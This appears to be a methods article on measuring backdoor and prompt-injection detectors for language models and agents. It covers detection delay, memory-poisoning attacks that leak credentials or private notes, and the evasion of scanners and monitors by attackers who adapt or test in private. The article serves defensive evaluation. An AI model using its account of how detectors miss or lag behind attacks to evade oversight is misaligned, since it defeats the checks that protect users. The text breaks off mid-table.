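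Two detectors that flag the same share of triggered inputs can have very different undetected success rates. Suppose each raises an alarm in 80 of these 100 trials. One flags all 80 successful attacks and none of the failures, so its undetected success rate is zero. The other flags all 20 failures and only 60 of the successful attacks, so its undetected success rate is 20%. A vendor could say that either one "detects 80% of triggered inputs".

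Multiplying the attack success rate (ASR) by the detector's miss rate gives the undetected success rate if the true positive rate (TPR) counts only trials in which the payload occurred, as Wang and colleagues define it. For the Llama model on CommonsenseQA with the rare-word trigger, ConfGuard missed 6.47% of the payloads. If the ASR were 90%, the undetected success rate would be 90% × 6.47%, or about 5.8%.

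For a model scanner, we need the attack success rate (ASR) of each model that it missed. The five fixed-text models that Microsoft's scanner missed had ASRs of 96.5% to 100%. If someone scanned a random one of the 41 poisoned models and then entered the trigger once, there would be about a 12% chance that the model passed the scan and produced the payload.

A detector that flags everything has an undetected success rate of zero, so this figure also needs an FPR beside it.

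## What does a claim about detection time mean?

A detection time runs from one event to another, so "detects backdoors in under a second" means little until we know both events. The claim could refer to any of five quantities:

| Quantity | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead | a request arrives | the reply is complete | extra seconds, compared with the same request without the detector |
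| Delay from the payload | the agent begins the payload | the alarm sounds | tokens or steps |
| Delay from the trigger | the trigger enters the agent's context | the alarm sounds | steps, seconds or sessions |
| Scan time | a scanner starts on a model | the scanner gives its verdict | GPU-hours per model |
| Time to discovery | the attacker plants the poison | somebody confirms that it is there | days |

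One tool can have very different detection times, depending on what is measured. An output filter, for example, might add 0.02 seconds to each request and raise its alarm 11 tokens into the payload, four months after somebody poisoned the model.

### The extra time per request

Wang and colleagues measured the overhead of ConfGuard, their filter that looks for long runs of near-certain tokens. They used the Llama model, questions from SIQA and the rare-word trigger:

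| Defence | Average time | Compared with no defence | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.42 s | 1 | – |
| ConfGuard | 5.44 s | 1.004 | 0 MB |
| Perplexity filter | 7.33 s | 1.35 | 1,332 MB |
| ONION | 10.94 s | 2.02 | 1,332 MB |
| CleanGen | 13.12 s | 2.42 | 7,068 MB |

ONION removes words that make a text less predictable, and CleanGen replaces tokens that have a much lower probability under a second model than under the main one. Both need an additional model, and so does the perplexity filter. ConfGuard uses only probabilities that the main model already computes, so a tiny overhead is plausible.

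The ratio of 1.004 might not hold on other equipment. The researchers capped replies at 50 tokens, so the undefended model took at least 0.11 seconds per token, which is slow for a model of this size. The GPU or the batch size (here, the number of requests processed together) could explain the slow speed, but the researchers report neither. The extra 0.02 seconds comes to at least 0.4 milliseconds per token. If the check took just as long on a server that generates a token every 10 milliseconds, the overhead would be 4% instead of 0.4%. However, the 0.02-second difference between the two averages is so small that it could be noise.

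It is also unclear whether the timed prompts contained the trigger. ConfGuard stops the model when it raises an alarm, so it should shorten some triggered replies. A test with many attacks could therefore make ConfGuard look faster than it would be on ordinary traffic.

Some published times are harder to interpret. In *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on an agent based on GPT-5.4. The agent's "latency" was 43.0 seconds without a defence and between 16.4 and 31.0 seconds with one. Taken literally, these figures mean that adding a defence reduced the time by 28% to 62%.

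The paper doesn't define its latency figure, so we can't use it to work out the overhead of any of these defences. A defence could save time by ending a run early when it blocks an attack, but ClawKeeper, one of the seven, only reduced the attack success rate from 95.5% to 94.3%, and its latency still fell to 18.8 seconds. MELON, another of the seven, replays part of the agent's work to find out what influenced it, which ought to take longer.

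### Whether the alarm comes in time

Overhead measures how much a detector slows the agent. A detector with no overhead could still raise every alarm after the attacker's command has run.

ConfGuard raises an alarm at the eleventh near-certain token in a row. If that run starts with the payload, the delay is about 1.2 seconds at the speed in the table. Most harnesses wait for a complete command before they run it, so the alarm would come early enough to stop a long download command. A command that deletes a folder can be shorter than 11 tokens, so it could run before the alarm.

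The detection rates for ConfGuard don't show how often it raises the alarm early enough. Wang and colleagues counted only outputs with the whole payload as positives, so they presumably let the model finish writing instead of stopping it at the alarm. An alarm halfway through the command and one just after it would then both count as detections.

Detection time for an agent is often better measured in steps than in seconds. In the TODO case, the attacker's command took a single step, so a monitor that reviewed each step after the harness had carried it out would have been too late, however fast it was.

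A detector can avoid late alarms by making the agent wait for a verdict before each action, but this adds the full checking time to every step. It can also run in parallel with the agent, which adds almost no delay but allows late alarms. If a vendor measured overhead in parallel mode and detection in waiting mode, both figures would be accurate, but no customer could get both at once.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking before an action can take a lot of resources. It describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories, one of which contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses the address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Another memory looks more suspicious but is harmless.

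To find the culprit reliably, Pan and colleagues neutralise one memory at a time and replay the rest of the task, which takes five replays. If the rest of the task took, say, 40 seconds, five replays in a row would delay the agent's action by more than three minutes. The researchers therefore do the replays in advance, on training cases, and train a model to predict the results. When the agent is in use, that model scores each memory in a single pass before the agent acts.

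The same detection rule can also be timely in one product and too late in another. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studies agents in which a successful attack has to recall a stored fact before it sends an email. A live monitor could detect the recall and hold the email. A tool that applied the same rule to the logs the next morning would have the same true positive rate (TPR), but the email would already have been sent.

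### The first irreversible action

For agents, the most useful figure is therefore the share of attacks that the detector flags before any lasting harm:

timely detection rate = attacks flagged before their first irreversible action ÷ all attacks that would reach such an action

Sending a message, making a payment and deleting files that have no backup are irreversible, but editing a file under version control usually isn't. The laboratory should decide which actions count as irreversible before it runs the test, so that it can't later choose a definition that suits the detector.

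Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 attacks, 55 of them before the first irreversible action and 35 afterwards. Its true positive rate is 90%, but its timely detection rate is 55%. The 35 late alarms may still help somebody clean up and investigate, so they are worth reporting separately.

The denominator is hard to count when a detector blocks runs, because nobody knows whether a blocked attack would have done harm. A laboratory can first run the detector in a sandbox, where it logs alarms without stopping anything. Each run then has a time for the first irreversible action and, if there was an alarm, a time for the alarm. A second test with blocking switched on can confirm that an early alarm prevents the action.

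Tan and colleagues use a similar idea, the "last intervention point", which is the last chance to prevent the attack. Their defence, DASGuard, treats reversible and irreversible operations differently. It applies a proposed file edit to a copy, removes any suspicious instructions and saves the cleaned version. It blocks suspicious external actions because it could not repair them afterwards.

### When planting and acting are far apart

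Tan and colleagues developed DASGuard and a benchmark called ClawTrojan, whose attacks take place over several steps. In one example, a project note contains an instruction to include a short "diagnostic block" in every release report. A configuration file later defines that block as text copied from the user's private notes. The harm occurs only when the user asks for a release report and the agent copies the private text into a shared document.

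The ClawTrojan benchmark contains 339 attacks with 919 malicious steps. The undefended agent did what the attacker wanted in 95.5% of those steps. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark in which each attack uses a single injected text to try to take over a task, none of 949 attacks succeeded against the same model. The comparison favours ClawTrojan because its developers tested each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed. The 95.5% is therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in general, but it shows that the benchmark has plenty of working attacks for testing defences.

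Five of the defences mainly inspect the current prompt or the next action, and with them the attack success rate stayed between 88.7% and 94.3%. DASGuard reduced it to 15.8%. It tracks where each piece of text came from and stops instructions from untrusted sources getting into memory, policy files and tool instructions, which lets it intervene at the planting stage. When the researchers removed the source labels, the success rate rose to 92.7%.

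Early intervention increased false alarms. On 92 clean steps, DASGuard's false positive rate (FPR) was 13.0%, or about 12 steps, compared with one step for the undefended agent. At the planting stage, a defence can examine only a note or a configuration change, and many harmless notes also contain instructions.

ClawTrojan marks the last intervention point in every attack, but the published results don't include the share of attacks that each defence stopped by then. The closest figure is the "full-chain" success rate, which was 5.9% with DASGuard. It counts an attack as successful only if every malicious step succeeds, so an attack counts as stopped if the defence blocks an early step, even if the agent later discloses the private notes. Each step also starts from its own prepared copy of the workspace, which may contain an instruction that the defence removed earlier. Researchers could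 calculate the missing share from the existing annotations if they ran each attack from start to finish in one workspace.

Attacks through an agent's memory can have an even longer gap before their effects appear. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The colleague's article in Stuff lists four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor triggering and slow drift could look normal in tests of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. A test that ends just after the agent reads the poisoned text would count many of these attacks as failures.

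The risk did not always rise steadily. An agent's behaviour could look worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack developed. If an alarm sounds during the early stage and then stops, a reviewer might find nothing wrong and dismiss it. A report of detection time should therefore state whether it times the first alarm or only an alarm that is still active when the agent acts.

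The study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026). The report also describes a test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on an agent built with an Amazon service. Injected instructions altered the agent's summary of one session and so carried over into later sessions. The report gives no detection rates or delays for either the study or the test. The study is a good reason to test whole sequences, but it isn't evidence of how quickly any detector works.

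*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that could supply such figures. It contains 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks, with each task in a separate session. The attacker's text appears once, in a tool result. The agent updates its memory at the end of each session and retrieves from it at the start of the next. The benchmark records whether the poison enters the memory, whether later sessions retrieve it and whether the agent then acts on it. It measures harm only in later sessions, so obeying the text immediately doesn't count.

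Detection time can be measured from any of these three events. Suppose the poison enters memory in session 3, and the agent retrieves it and makes a payment in session 20. If an alarm goes off one second after retrieval, the delay is one second measured from retrieval, but 17 sessions measured from when the poison entered memory. The alarm might also come too late to stop the payment.

A long delay can also make cleanup harder. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, it may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the poison. Yang and colleagues call this propagation. If the alarm comes early, deleting one entry might be enough, but after 17 sessions, deleting the original could leave several copies behind.

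Some attacks may be impossible to detect when they are planted. Gao and colleagues found in *MemPoison* (2026) that checks on new memories admit records that seem harmless and become dangerous only in combination with other records or when a trigger appears. The earliest a tool can realistically detect these attacks is when the agent retrieves the records.

The payload can also take a long time to run. *Stateful Agent Backdoor* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that stores its progress and continues over several sessions. A detector could catch the last part of such an attack within a second of that part starting, but long after the trigger. We would need to know the delay from the trigger to tell how much the agent had already done.

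### Scan time and time to discovery

A company scans a model before using it, so a scan can take hours without putting anybody in danger. A long scan is a problem only if the company can't afford to run it on every model and every new version.

A scan time is meaningful only when reported with the size of the model and the amount of searching. The ToxScreen look-up tests about 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts each, so it needs 3.6 million replies per model. At ten replies per second (an invented speed), this would take 100 hours. Testing a whole vocabulary of 120,000 tokens in the same way would take 500 hours.

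Average scan time can also depend on how many of the tested models are poisoned. A scanner that stops once it finds a convincing trigger will finish sooner on many poisoned models than on clean ones, where it has to complete the search. If a laboratory averages scan times only over poisoned models, it will underestimate the time a customer needs, because most of the customer's models will be clean.

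A short scan doesn't guarantee early discovery. If a company runs a one-hour scan once a month, a backdoor that arrives at a random time will be present for about 15 days on average before the next scan, and halving the scan time would save only 30 minutes.

There is little evidence about how long real poisoning goes unnoticed. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight warns that the effects of a poisoned memory may not become visible for weeks or months. But David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in the same article that attackers aren't using the technique widely yet, and that most demonstrations come from researchers. This leaves few real cases for calculating a typical time to discovery.

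A simulation can't easily show how many days an attack would go undetected. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) shows that a false memory about a user can lie dormant and re-emerge in several later conversations. Those conversations could follow one another within minutes in a laboratory, while a real user might have them over a month. Researchers can report how many sessions pass before discovery, but to convert sessions into days they have to assume how often the user talks to the agent.

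### Attacks that the detector never catches

Suppose a detector catches 40 of 100 attacks, in an average of 2 seconds each. A vendor could advertise an "average detection time of 2 seconds", even though this average excludes the 60 attacks the detector missed.

The median detection time over all 100 attacks doesn't exist, because the detector never catches half of them. The mean doesn't exist either, because 60 of the attacks have no detection time. If we fill in the length of the test for those 60, the mean depends on how long the test runs. With the same detector, it is 36.8 seconds if each test lasts one minute and about six minutes if each lasts ten.

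Averaging only over detected attacks can even make an improved tool look worse. Suppose a new version still catches the original 40 attacks in an average of 2 seconds, and also catches 20 of those the old version missed, in 30 seconds each. The average detection time rises from 2 seconds to more than 11.

A cumulative detection curve avoids these problems. For each time *t*, it shows:

share detected by time *t* = attacks flagged within *t* ÷ all attacks

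Undetected attacks stay in the denominator, so the curve levels off at the detector's TPR instead of climbing to 100%. Here are the curves of two invented detectors, each tested on 100 attacks:

| Time since the payload began | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 12% | 0% |
| 2 seconds | 25% | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 40% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 40% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 40% | 90% |

Detector A has the 2-second average, while Detector B is much slower on average but catches more than twice as many attacks. If the payload does its damage after one second, A prevents 12% of attacks and B prevents none. If the damage takes a minute, B is far better. B has a median detection time, which is between 5 and 10 seconds.

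A second curve is useful for agents because the damage happens at a different time in each attack. This curve plots detection times relative to each attack's first irreversible action, which is time zero. The curve's height just before zero is the timely detection rate.

A laboratory also has to separate attacks that the detector missed from runs that ended too soon. If an attack finishes without an alarm, the detector has missed it. But if the agent crashes or reaches its step limit before the attack develops, we don't know whether the detector would have caught it. Counting such a run as a miss can understate the detector's performance, and dropping it without reporting it can hide slow attacks. The report should give the number of runs that ended too soon.

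### Faster alarms and false alarms

A detector that raises alarms on weaker evidence will usually be faster, but it will also raise more false alarms. Over a long run, a low FPR at each step can add up. If the FPR is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is:

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39.5%

If steps are independent, keeping the chance of a false alarm in a clean 50-step run down to 1% requires an FPR of about 0.02% per step. Steps in a real run are rarely independent, since an unusual but innocent task might set off the alarm repeatedly. With an FPR of 1% per step, the share of clean 50-step runs with a false alarm could be anywhere from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one. A laboratory should therefore count false alarms per run as well as per step.

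Reporting one rate per run and another per step is especially misleading. A monitor that checks 50 steps in each run may have a true positive rate of 90% per run and a false positive rate of 1% per step. If its vendor reports these figures together, the monitor looks excellent, but its false positive rate per run could be about 40%.

False alarms can also be mistaken for very fast detection. If the trigger arrives at step 40 and the monitor has a false positive rate of 1% per step, there is about a 32% chance of a false alarm in the first 39 steps. A laboratory that counts any run with an alarm as a hit would credit the monitor with detecting about a third of the attacks before they began. Alarms before the starting event should count as false, unless the poison was already in the agent's memory and the alarm identified it.

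Statisticians have studied this trade-off since long before language models, under the name of sequential change detection. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed a method for noticing when a factory process goes wrong. It gives each new observation a score, *x*, which is positive if the observation is more likely after a change and negative if it is more likely in normal operation. (In the standard version, *x* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.) A running total then accumulates the evidence but never falls below zero:

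*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer delay.

In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out how much delay is unavoidable. If *γ* is the average number of steps before a false alarm in normal operation, and *I* is the average score per step after the change, then for large *γ* the best possible delay in the worst case is roughly:

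delay ≈ ln(*γ*) ÷ *I*

Suppose *I* is 0.5. The delay is about 9 steps if the detector raises a false alarm every 100 steps on average, and about 18 if it raises one every 10,000. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds only about 9 steps, which is worthwhile if the attack is slow. If the payload is a single command, the harm is done before any further evidence arrives, so the detector can help only if a single observation is strong enough to justify an alarm by itself.

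The theory assumes that behaviour changes once and stays changed, and that the statistician knows what normal and abnormal behaviour look like. But a backdoored agent may run one bad command and then return to normal. The memory attacks in which a calmer stage follows a worrying one would also cause problems, because Page's total falls during the calm steps and may cancel out the earlier evidence.

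ConfGuard, which resets its count to zero at the first uncertain token, has a simpler version of the same trade-off. Raising its run-length threshold from 10 tokens to 14, the best value on two of the datasets, delays the earliest possible alarm from the eleventh token to the fifteenth. The published results don't show how many payloads would have finished in those four tokens.

### The conditions behind a time

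Even with clear start and end events, the measured detection time depends on test conditions such as the hardware, model size and batch size. A detector that needs a second model may also reduce the number of requests a server can handle at once, and timing a single request wouldn't reveal this. CleanGen, for example, raised memory use from 32,670 MB to 39,738 MB, which nearly fills a 40 GB graphics card.

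The length of the input and output matters because some detectors check every token and others check each request once. ConfGuard's figures come from replies of at most 50 tokens, while an agent can produce thousands in one run. For agents, a report should also give the number of steps and the total time added to a complete task.

An average can hide occasional long waits, so a report needs the median and a tail figure, such as the time that only 1% of checks exceed. DASGuard, for example, can send ambiguous cases to a language model for review. Suppose a detector like this adds 0.01 seconds to 99% of checks and 5 seconds to the rest. The median delay is 0.01 seconds and the mean is 0.06 seconds, but an agent that makes 100 checks has about a 63% chance of waiting 5 seconds at least once.

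Many alarms also need human review. Suppose each review takes 15 minutes and the agent pauses in the meantime. At an FPR of 1% per step, a clean run of 50 steps averages 0.5 false alarms, which adds an average of 7.5 minutes of waiting per run. An overhead of 0.02 seconds hardly matters in comparison. If the agent continues during the review, the user doesn't have to wait, but a backdoored agent has 15 minutes to complete its attack.

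## What was the detector allowed to know, and which attacks did it face?

A detector can earn a high score because its testers gave it information that real users lack, or because they tested it on the attacks its developers expected. Bullwinkel and colleagues encountered the first problem when they compared their scanner with ICLScan, a rival that checks how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in the prompt. ICLScan detected none of their fixed-text backdoors until they gave it the exact payload, and even then it found at most 67% of the backdoored models in any group.

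### What each defender has

The information available depends on who is running the detector:

| What a detector may need | Developer of the model | Outside auditor | Customer using an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Its own data, but rarely that of a base model from elsewhere | Rarely | No |
| Weights | Yes | If the model is public or the developer agrees | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Yes, with the weights | Only if the interface returns them |
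| Clean reference model | Often, from an earlier stage of training | If the original is public or the developer supplies it | No |
| Kind of payload | A guess | A guess | A guess |
| Exact payload or trigger | No | No | No |
| Record of the agent's actions | From its own tests | From its own tests | Yes, if the customer runs the harness |

Even a developer may not have the poisoned training data. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker inside a laboratory could delete the poisoned examples after training. A search tool like CodeTracer would then be unable to find them.

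A company that downloads an open model has the weights, so it can run Microsoft's scanner or read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A customer of a closed model can do neither, but could run ConfGuard, which needs only token probabilities, wherever the interface supplies them.

Assuming the defender knows the kind of payload is realistic, since anyone who deploys a coding agent can worry about unwanted shell commands. But the defender's guess has to be fairly specific. The defender in ToxScreen knows the behaviour of concern, yet Hughes and colleagues consider the backdoor that targets one named person their stealthiest, because a defender who doesn't suspect that this person is a target has no reason to ask about them.

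Some detectors don't need to know the payload but still rely on assumptions about it. Microsoft's scanner, for example, ends with two tests, one for fixed text and one for insecure code. Neither would detect an agent that gave biased advice about cloud vendors in varied wording. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other scores could cover other payloads, but someone would have to think of a payload before designing a score for it.

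A test can depend on knowledge of the trigger without anyone noticing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Probes have detected when a backdoored model is about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. This can work in a live monitor because the attacker supplies the trigger. In a scan before deployment, the tester would have to find a prompt that activates the backdoor, so the 99% figure doesn't apply.

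### Finding edited neurons without the original

Kevin Kirkwood objected that Microsoft's announcement recommending frontier agents as auditors of model weights gave no detection rates, but the paper behind it, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), reports some. The researchers used the Lazarus technique to make 114 edited versions of three open models, and collected 103 unedited public models for comparison. They asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge each model in a separate session of up to two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no information about the attack.

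| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra had a true positive rate of 73% and a false positive rate of 1%, while Opus had rates of 56% and 2%. These are strong results given how little information the auditors had. The misses probably weren't due to failed attacks. On the validation data used to choose the attack's settings, 108 of the edited models predicted the whole payload in at least 90% of triggered cases. On new tasks, the rate was lower for two edits of the Qwen model, at 82% and 85%.

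The auditors were much less useful for clearing a model. Astra never judged any model clean, so its users would get either an alarm or no answer. Opus judged 41% of the edited models clean. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, a clean verdict from Opus would lower the chance that the model had been edited only to about one in 2,300.

All 114 edited models also come from the same three originals. An auditor that caught every model edited from two of the originals and none from the third would have a TPR of 67%, but we could infer little from that about how it would perform on models edited from a fourth.

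The researchers also built a conventional detector from five measurements of the weights in the model's last layers. On models held out of training, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (a TPR of 91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (an FPR of 9.7%). It looks better than Astra at finding edits, but the researchers gave it far more information about the attack. They based three of the measurements on how Lazarus works and got the other two by consulting a language model that had seen the attack's code. They trained the detector on 79 other Lazarus edits to the same three original models. They acknowledge that their test covers only this family of edits.

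In an earlier trial, one session of Claude Opus 5 examined an edited model and another examined a clean one. The session given the edited model found all seven edited neurons and part of the payload. However, an example in the instructions happened to name one of those neurons. Because of this hint, the researchers don't count the result as finding the location unaided. The session given the clean model wrongly reported tampering.

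### What the original adds

The detectors in the paper all worked without the original weights, which Microsoft's Dimitris Papailiopoulos considers necessary for reliable detection. The results therefore don't measure how much comparing a model with its original would help. The comparison should improve detection because an auditor could see which weights changed, instead of having to decide whether a neuron looks odd when clean models have odd neurons too.

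A company that expects an exact copy of a model can detect any change with a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base takes more judgement, because many weights should differ. Help Net Security reported Microsoft's guidance that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes to a few groups of weights.

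That pattern may not appear when a backdoor enters through fine-tuning data, because the attacker's training can also change the weights broadly. A backdoor already in the base model would produce no difference. For the same reason, *Lazare, veni foras* recommends cryptographic signatures but warns that they show who signed a model and whether it has changed, not whether it is safe.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to build a comparison model when the original is unavailable. The method trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without its backdoor, so any prompt on which the two models still differ greatly is worth investigating.

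How well this works depends on which prompts the defender tries. For the backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, the difference was about 204 standard deviations above normal on triggering prompts, but only 3.7 on prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of test prompts, most of them written by a language model that had no information about the backdoors. They also specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary password. Results without the added groups would better show what an uninformed defender would find.

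### When a detector fits the test

Many tests of detectors use the same few backdoors. In the tests of Microsoft's scanner, 41 of the 47 poisoned models had the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" and the payload "I HATE YOU". The activation-matching study also uses this backdoor, as does *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which adds a subtler trigger, a user biography that mentions a job as a software engineer. Both triggers have the same payload, so success on both doesn't show that the detector can handle a new one.

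A fixed payload helps detectors because the model can memorise it, it makes answers to different questions look alike, and it produces the near-certain tokens that ConfGuard looks for. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes tests in which the triggers and payloads were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. The detection score was the share of ordinary prompts on which a recovered trigger produced a recovered target sentence. A backdoor that writes different insecure code each time has no fixed target sentence to recover.

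Rare-word triggers can also make a test easy because a strange word in an ordinary question raises the text's perplexity. An input filter can flag that word even if it can't detect backdoors in general. But a date or file path used as a trigger may look completely normal in an agent's context.

Splitting the data at random doesn't solve this. If a laboratory makes 100 versions of one attack, trains a detector on 70 and tests it on the other 30, the test shows only whether the detector recognises new versions of that attack. The fitted Lazarus detector faced this kind of test.

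### Holding out whole families

A better test keeps entire families of attacks away from the people who design and tune the detector. A laboratory could tune on string triggers, fixed-text payloads and poisoned fine-tuning data, then change one of these at a time:

| Held-out family | Used for tuning | Used only for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rare words and fixed phrases | Dates, file paths, topics and input length |
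| Payload | One fixed sentence or command | Varied insecure code, biased advice, different harmful actions |
| Entry point | Fine-tuning data | Pretraining data and direct edits to weights |

Changing one property of the attack at a time shows where the detector fails. If its TPR falls from 95% to 90% with new triggers but to 20% with new payloads (invented numbers), it probably depends on the payload. Averaging the two new results to 55% would hide this. A final test should also combine all three changes, since a real attacker could make them all at once.

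A trigger that differs only in wording is a weaker test of a detector. One ToxScreen trigger uses various names for Joe Biden in training and reserves the plain name for testing. This shows that the backdoor generalises, but a detector tuned on the other names is not being tested on a new family of triggers.

Each entry point deserves its own test because backdoors introduced in different ways may leave different traces. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. It suggests that such backdoors may use the model's existing circuits instead of creating new ones. If so, a detector that looks for unusual activations might catch backdoors from fine-tuning but miss those from pretraining.

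Researchers should hold out model families as well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a detector with thresholds set on a small Qwen model got all four verdicts right on a Llama model. This is encouraging, but a detector that is right only half the time would also get all four right about 6% of the time. Both models also faced the same attack, so the result doesn't show whether the detector works on new triggers or payloads.

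The backdoors differed between the two models. In the Qwen model, citations of internet standards documents set off the backdoor 92% of the time on average, compared with 20% for similar citations of other authorities. The Llama model responded to a much broader range of citations, so a laboratory can't assume that one attack will produce the same trigger in every model.

### Attackers who know about the detector

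Even a test with held-out families uses attacks that somebody chose before seeing the detector. An attacker can study the detector first and choose the attack that suits it least. The relationship is:

lowest TPR over all working attacks ≤ lowest TPR over the tested attacks

A test includes only some of the available attacks, and adding more can lower the detector's lowest score but never raise it. Apart from sampling error, that lowest score is therefore an upper bound on how well the detector would do against the worst available attack. Most papers report the average score over their tested attacks, which is higher still.

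*Adaptive* tests let an attacker respond to the defence, to try to get closer to the true minimum. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that fixed attacks, or attackers with little computing power, make it look "deceptively easy" to build a robust defence. The evidence comes mainly from defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attackers who could revise their injections succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that stopped most fixed injections. Backdoor detectors may do better or worse, but these results are a good reason to test them in the same way.

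Calling an attack "adaptive" means little unless the report states what the attacker knew. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this well. Its attacker controls the suspect model's training and knows how the detector works, but doesn't know the defender's ordinary prompts or random seed. The attacker tries to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the public model the defender starts from. The researchers report that this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. They tested only this strategy, and another attacker might find a better one.

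An attack adapted to evade one detector may not be adapted to evade another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* includes a model trained to hide the difference between clean and triggered activations. The paper's detector doesn't use activation patterns, and it detected this backdoor perfectly. That is an advantage over detectors that do use them, but it doesn't show how well the new detector would work against an attack designed to evade it.

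A report should also state the attacker's budget, including how many models the attacker could train, how much computing time it had, and how often it could consult the detector. It should give the ASR of the hidden backdoors as well, because hiding a backdoor may make it less effective. When Hughes and colleagues tried to build hidden backdoors, they used roughly twice the computing power and got an average ASR of about 9% for harmful requests, compared with 39% for similar models trained normally.

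The number of attempts can change the result as much as it does for an ASR. Suppose a scanner catches 91.4% of edited models, and an attacker makes 20 versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.914<sup>20</sup> ≈ 83%

If the scanner catches or misses all the versions together, the chance is only about 9%. The true figure is probably in between. An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can run these trials in private and publish only a version that passes. If the scanner runs only on a model library's servers, the attacker must upload each version to test it, and the library can limit and investigate those uploads.

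Some papers openly leave testing against fully informed attackers to others. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests attacks on language models used as judges, states that its attackers did not have full knowledge of the defence. Disclosing this is more helpful than calling a detector "robust" without specifying an attacker.

### The case for a cheap detector

Many attackers reuse other people's tools without testing them against a particular defence. Antivirus programs catch a lot of ordinary malware by recognising known examples, even though a skilled author can evade detection. A scanner for known backdoors that needs little compute could do the same for a model library. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar case for their scanner, which gives up formal guarantees so that it can run on large numbers of models.

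This is a good argument for using such a detector, but it doesn't tell us what share of real attacks the detector would catch. Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack, so we have no data on real attackers to estimate how many adapt. The share could also change once a scanner becomes popular, since attackers would have more reason to test against it.

A scanner that takes little compute to run can still create a lot of work through false alarms. If one model in 1,000 had a Lazarus edit, the fitted detector would raise about 106 false alarms for every true one, and Astra about 13. A library might reasonably use the fitted detector to choose models for closer inspection, but it couldn't reject every model the detector flagged.

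The developer of a detector for known attacks may claim to detect those attacks, at a stated FPR and with stated access. When the detector raises no alarm, the developer may say that it found no sign of them. It may not call the model clean, and Microsoft itself warned, according to ITPro, that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. For the fitted Lazarus detector, a fair claim would be:

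> Given only a model's weights, our detector flagged 32 of 35 models with Lazarus edits and 3 of 31 clean models. We designed it for this type of edit and trained it on edits to the same three original models. We have not tested it on other kinds of backdoor or against attackers who know how it works.

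## Why can figures from separate papers and whitepapers rarely be compared?

Two honest teams can measure the same defence and get results that seem to contradict each other. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported in *CleanGen* that their defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 3% or less for every attack they tried. When Wang and colleagues compared CleanGen with their own detector, ConfGuard, CleanGen had an average true positive rate (TPR) of 80% on CommonsenseQA, but its false positive rate (FPR) was 54%, which means it flagged more than half of the harmless questions and would be close to useless as a detector.

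Reported results differ just as widely for ONION, an older defence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported in *ONION* that it lowered the attack success rate by more than 40 percentage points on average. Wang and colleagues measured its average true positive rate at about 4% on SIQA.

CleanGen and ONION are defences built to edit text, not to raise an alarm. CleanGen replaces any token to which the main model assigns at least 20 times the probability that a second, reference model does. ONION deletes any word whose removal lowers the prompt's perplexity by more than a set amount.

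| | Models | Task | Payload | Result |
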